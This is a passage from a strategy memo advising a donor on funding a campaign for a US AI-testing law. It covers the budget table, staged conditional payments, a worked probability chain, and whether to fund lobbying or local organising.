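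The industry may respond with ads that don't mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Fact sheets about model testing won't counter ads like these. The donor should keep the reserve in the 501(c)(4), which can defend legislators who voted yes. She might release it when opponents spend more than $5 million in her 15 states within three months. Waiting until target voters repeat the industry's slogan in surveys would be too late.

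A law would also need defending after it passed. Officials would have to write the testing rules, companies might challenge those rules in court, and a later Congress could repeal the law, as Congress did with much of the 2022 climate law. Silence from the legislators who voted for the law would suggest that it is losing political support. If no law passes, the money set aside to defend it can pay for another attempt under the next president.

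### The budget and its conditions

| Use | 501(c)(3) | 501(c)(4) | Total | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local organising | $10m | $20m | $30m | Produces pressure from voters whom particular senators represent |
| Advertising | $6m | $12m | $18m | Supports the organisers, once tests show an effect |
| Direct contact with legislators | $2m | $12m | $14m | A few Republicans will decide the vote |
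| Reserve for the counter-campaign | $0 | $12m | $12m | Opponents will reply when a bill starts moving |
| Defending the law | $4m | $6m | $10m | Rules and repeal attempts come after the vote |
| Messengers and partner groups | $4m | $2m | $6m | Republican voters need to hear from people they trust |
| Legal, accounting and management | $2m | $4m | $6m | Two linked bodies must keep separate accounts |
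| Testing and measurement | $2m | $2m | $4m | Pays for dozens of surveys and one or two large holdout tests |
| **Total** | **$30m** | **$70m** | **$100m** | |

The donor can commit the whole sum privately and still release it in stages, with an independent evaluator judging whether the campaign has met the conditions:

- January 2027, $30 million without conditions. This pays for the first year and guarantees the organisers' salaries for 18 months, since good people will not take a job that depends on next quarter's poll.
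- January 2028, $25 million if at least two more Republican senators support the bill and most of the people contacting legislators are new to the campaign. If the advertisements have failed their tests, their share goes to organising.
- January 2029, $23 million if the new president or the new Senate gives the bill a realistic chance.
- At any time, $22 million from the two reserves when the agreed triggers occur.

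If leaders schedule a vote early, the donor should pay the second instalment sooner. The conditions should depend on things the campaign can influence, because an AI accident or a change of Senate leader could change the bill's prospects whatever the campaign does. If the donor rewrites a condition after the campaign has missed it, the payment is no longer conditional.

### What the chain of probabilities implies

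The Alliance's reasoning had four links from advertisement to law. The table assigns each link an invented probability of holding. Multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018, so the campaign would have about a 1.8 percent chance of changing the outcome. The last column shows the effect of raising one link's probability by ten percentage points while keeping the others fixed.

| Link | Chance | Result with ten points more |
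|---|---|---|
| Advertisements raise urgency | 0.5 | 2.16% |
| Urgency becomes pressure | 0.4 | 2.25% |
| Pressure moves legislators | 0.3 | 2.40% |
| Legislators pass a law | 0.3 | 2.40% |

Adding ten points helps most at the weakest links. The third and last links are tied for weakest, but the last depends heavily on the president and the Senate's leaders, whom a donor can do little to influence. Extra money is therefore best spent on the third link, making pressure more likely to move particular legislators. Advertising would be a better buy only if adding ten points to the first link cost less than 60 percent of what it costs at the third.

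Even a 1.8 percent chance can justify a $100 million campaign if the law would bring the public net benefits of more than about $5.6 billion.

The links are also not independent. Multiplying is correct only if each figure is the chance that a link holds once the earlier ones have held, but people usually estimate each link by itself. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 10 percent chance of happening and would raise the four chances to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. If the averages stay as they are in the table, the chance that all four hold rises to about 3.1 percent. Some of that gain would not be due to the campaign, because Congress might act after an accident anyway. Success at one link can also make another less likely to hold. For example, advertisements that make Democrats more worried could lead Republican senators to see the bill as the other party's cause.

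### Leaving out mass advertising

The simple chain understates the campaign's chances because it assumes that the whole campaign fails if the advertisements do. Organisers could still recruit people who were already worried about AI. If the chance of creating pressure is 0.4 when the advertisements work and 0.3 when they do not, the average is 0.35. The campaign's chance of changing the outcome is then 0.35 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3.2 percent.

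Suppose the donor drops the advertising and gives the $18 million to organisers and lobbyists. She relies on existing worry, so the first link drops out of the calculation. The extra staff keep the chance of creating pressure at 0.35 and raise the chance of moving legislators to 0.35. The result is 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.3, or about 3.7 percent.

Half a percentage point is too small a difference to trust when every input is a guess. If successful advertisements raised the chance of pressure to 0.5 instead of 0.4, the two plans would be almost equal, so it makes sense to hold back most of the advertising money until the test results are in. Mass advertising would become more attractive if public worry about AI started to fall, or if opponents began giving voters their first impression of the bill.

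### Legislators or their voters

Some advocates would go further and put most of the money into direct contact with legislators. They argue that good proposals fail because nobody in Congress takes them up. An aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic, would have one hour a year for each proposal. A person the aide trusts, who can explain the testing bill in 20 minutes, may achieve more than a million views of an advertisement. The campaign would also have few people to persuade, since between four and 11 Republican senators could decide the matter and most of the public already wants rules.

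Others think that only visible public demand moves politicians. Legislators hear from skilled lobbyists on both sides, and a senator can agree with a briefing and still vote no to avoid a primary challenge. On this view, lobbyists are useful mainly for telling senators about demand that voters have already shown.

The choice depends on why each senator hesitates. A senator who has not studied the bill needs a good explanation, while one who fears the voters at home needs to hear from them. The donor's lobbyists could find out cheaply by talking to each undecided senator's aides in the first two months. Because the Republican president has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, fear of voters is probably the larger obstacle for most of the Republicans she needs. That favours spending more on organisers in their states than on lobbyists in Washington, as the budget does. The case for national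 advertising is much weaker, because most of it would reach people those senators do not represent.
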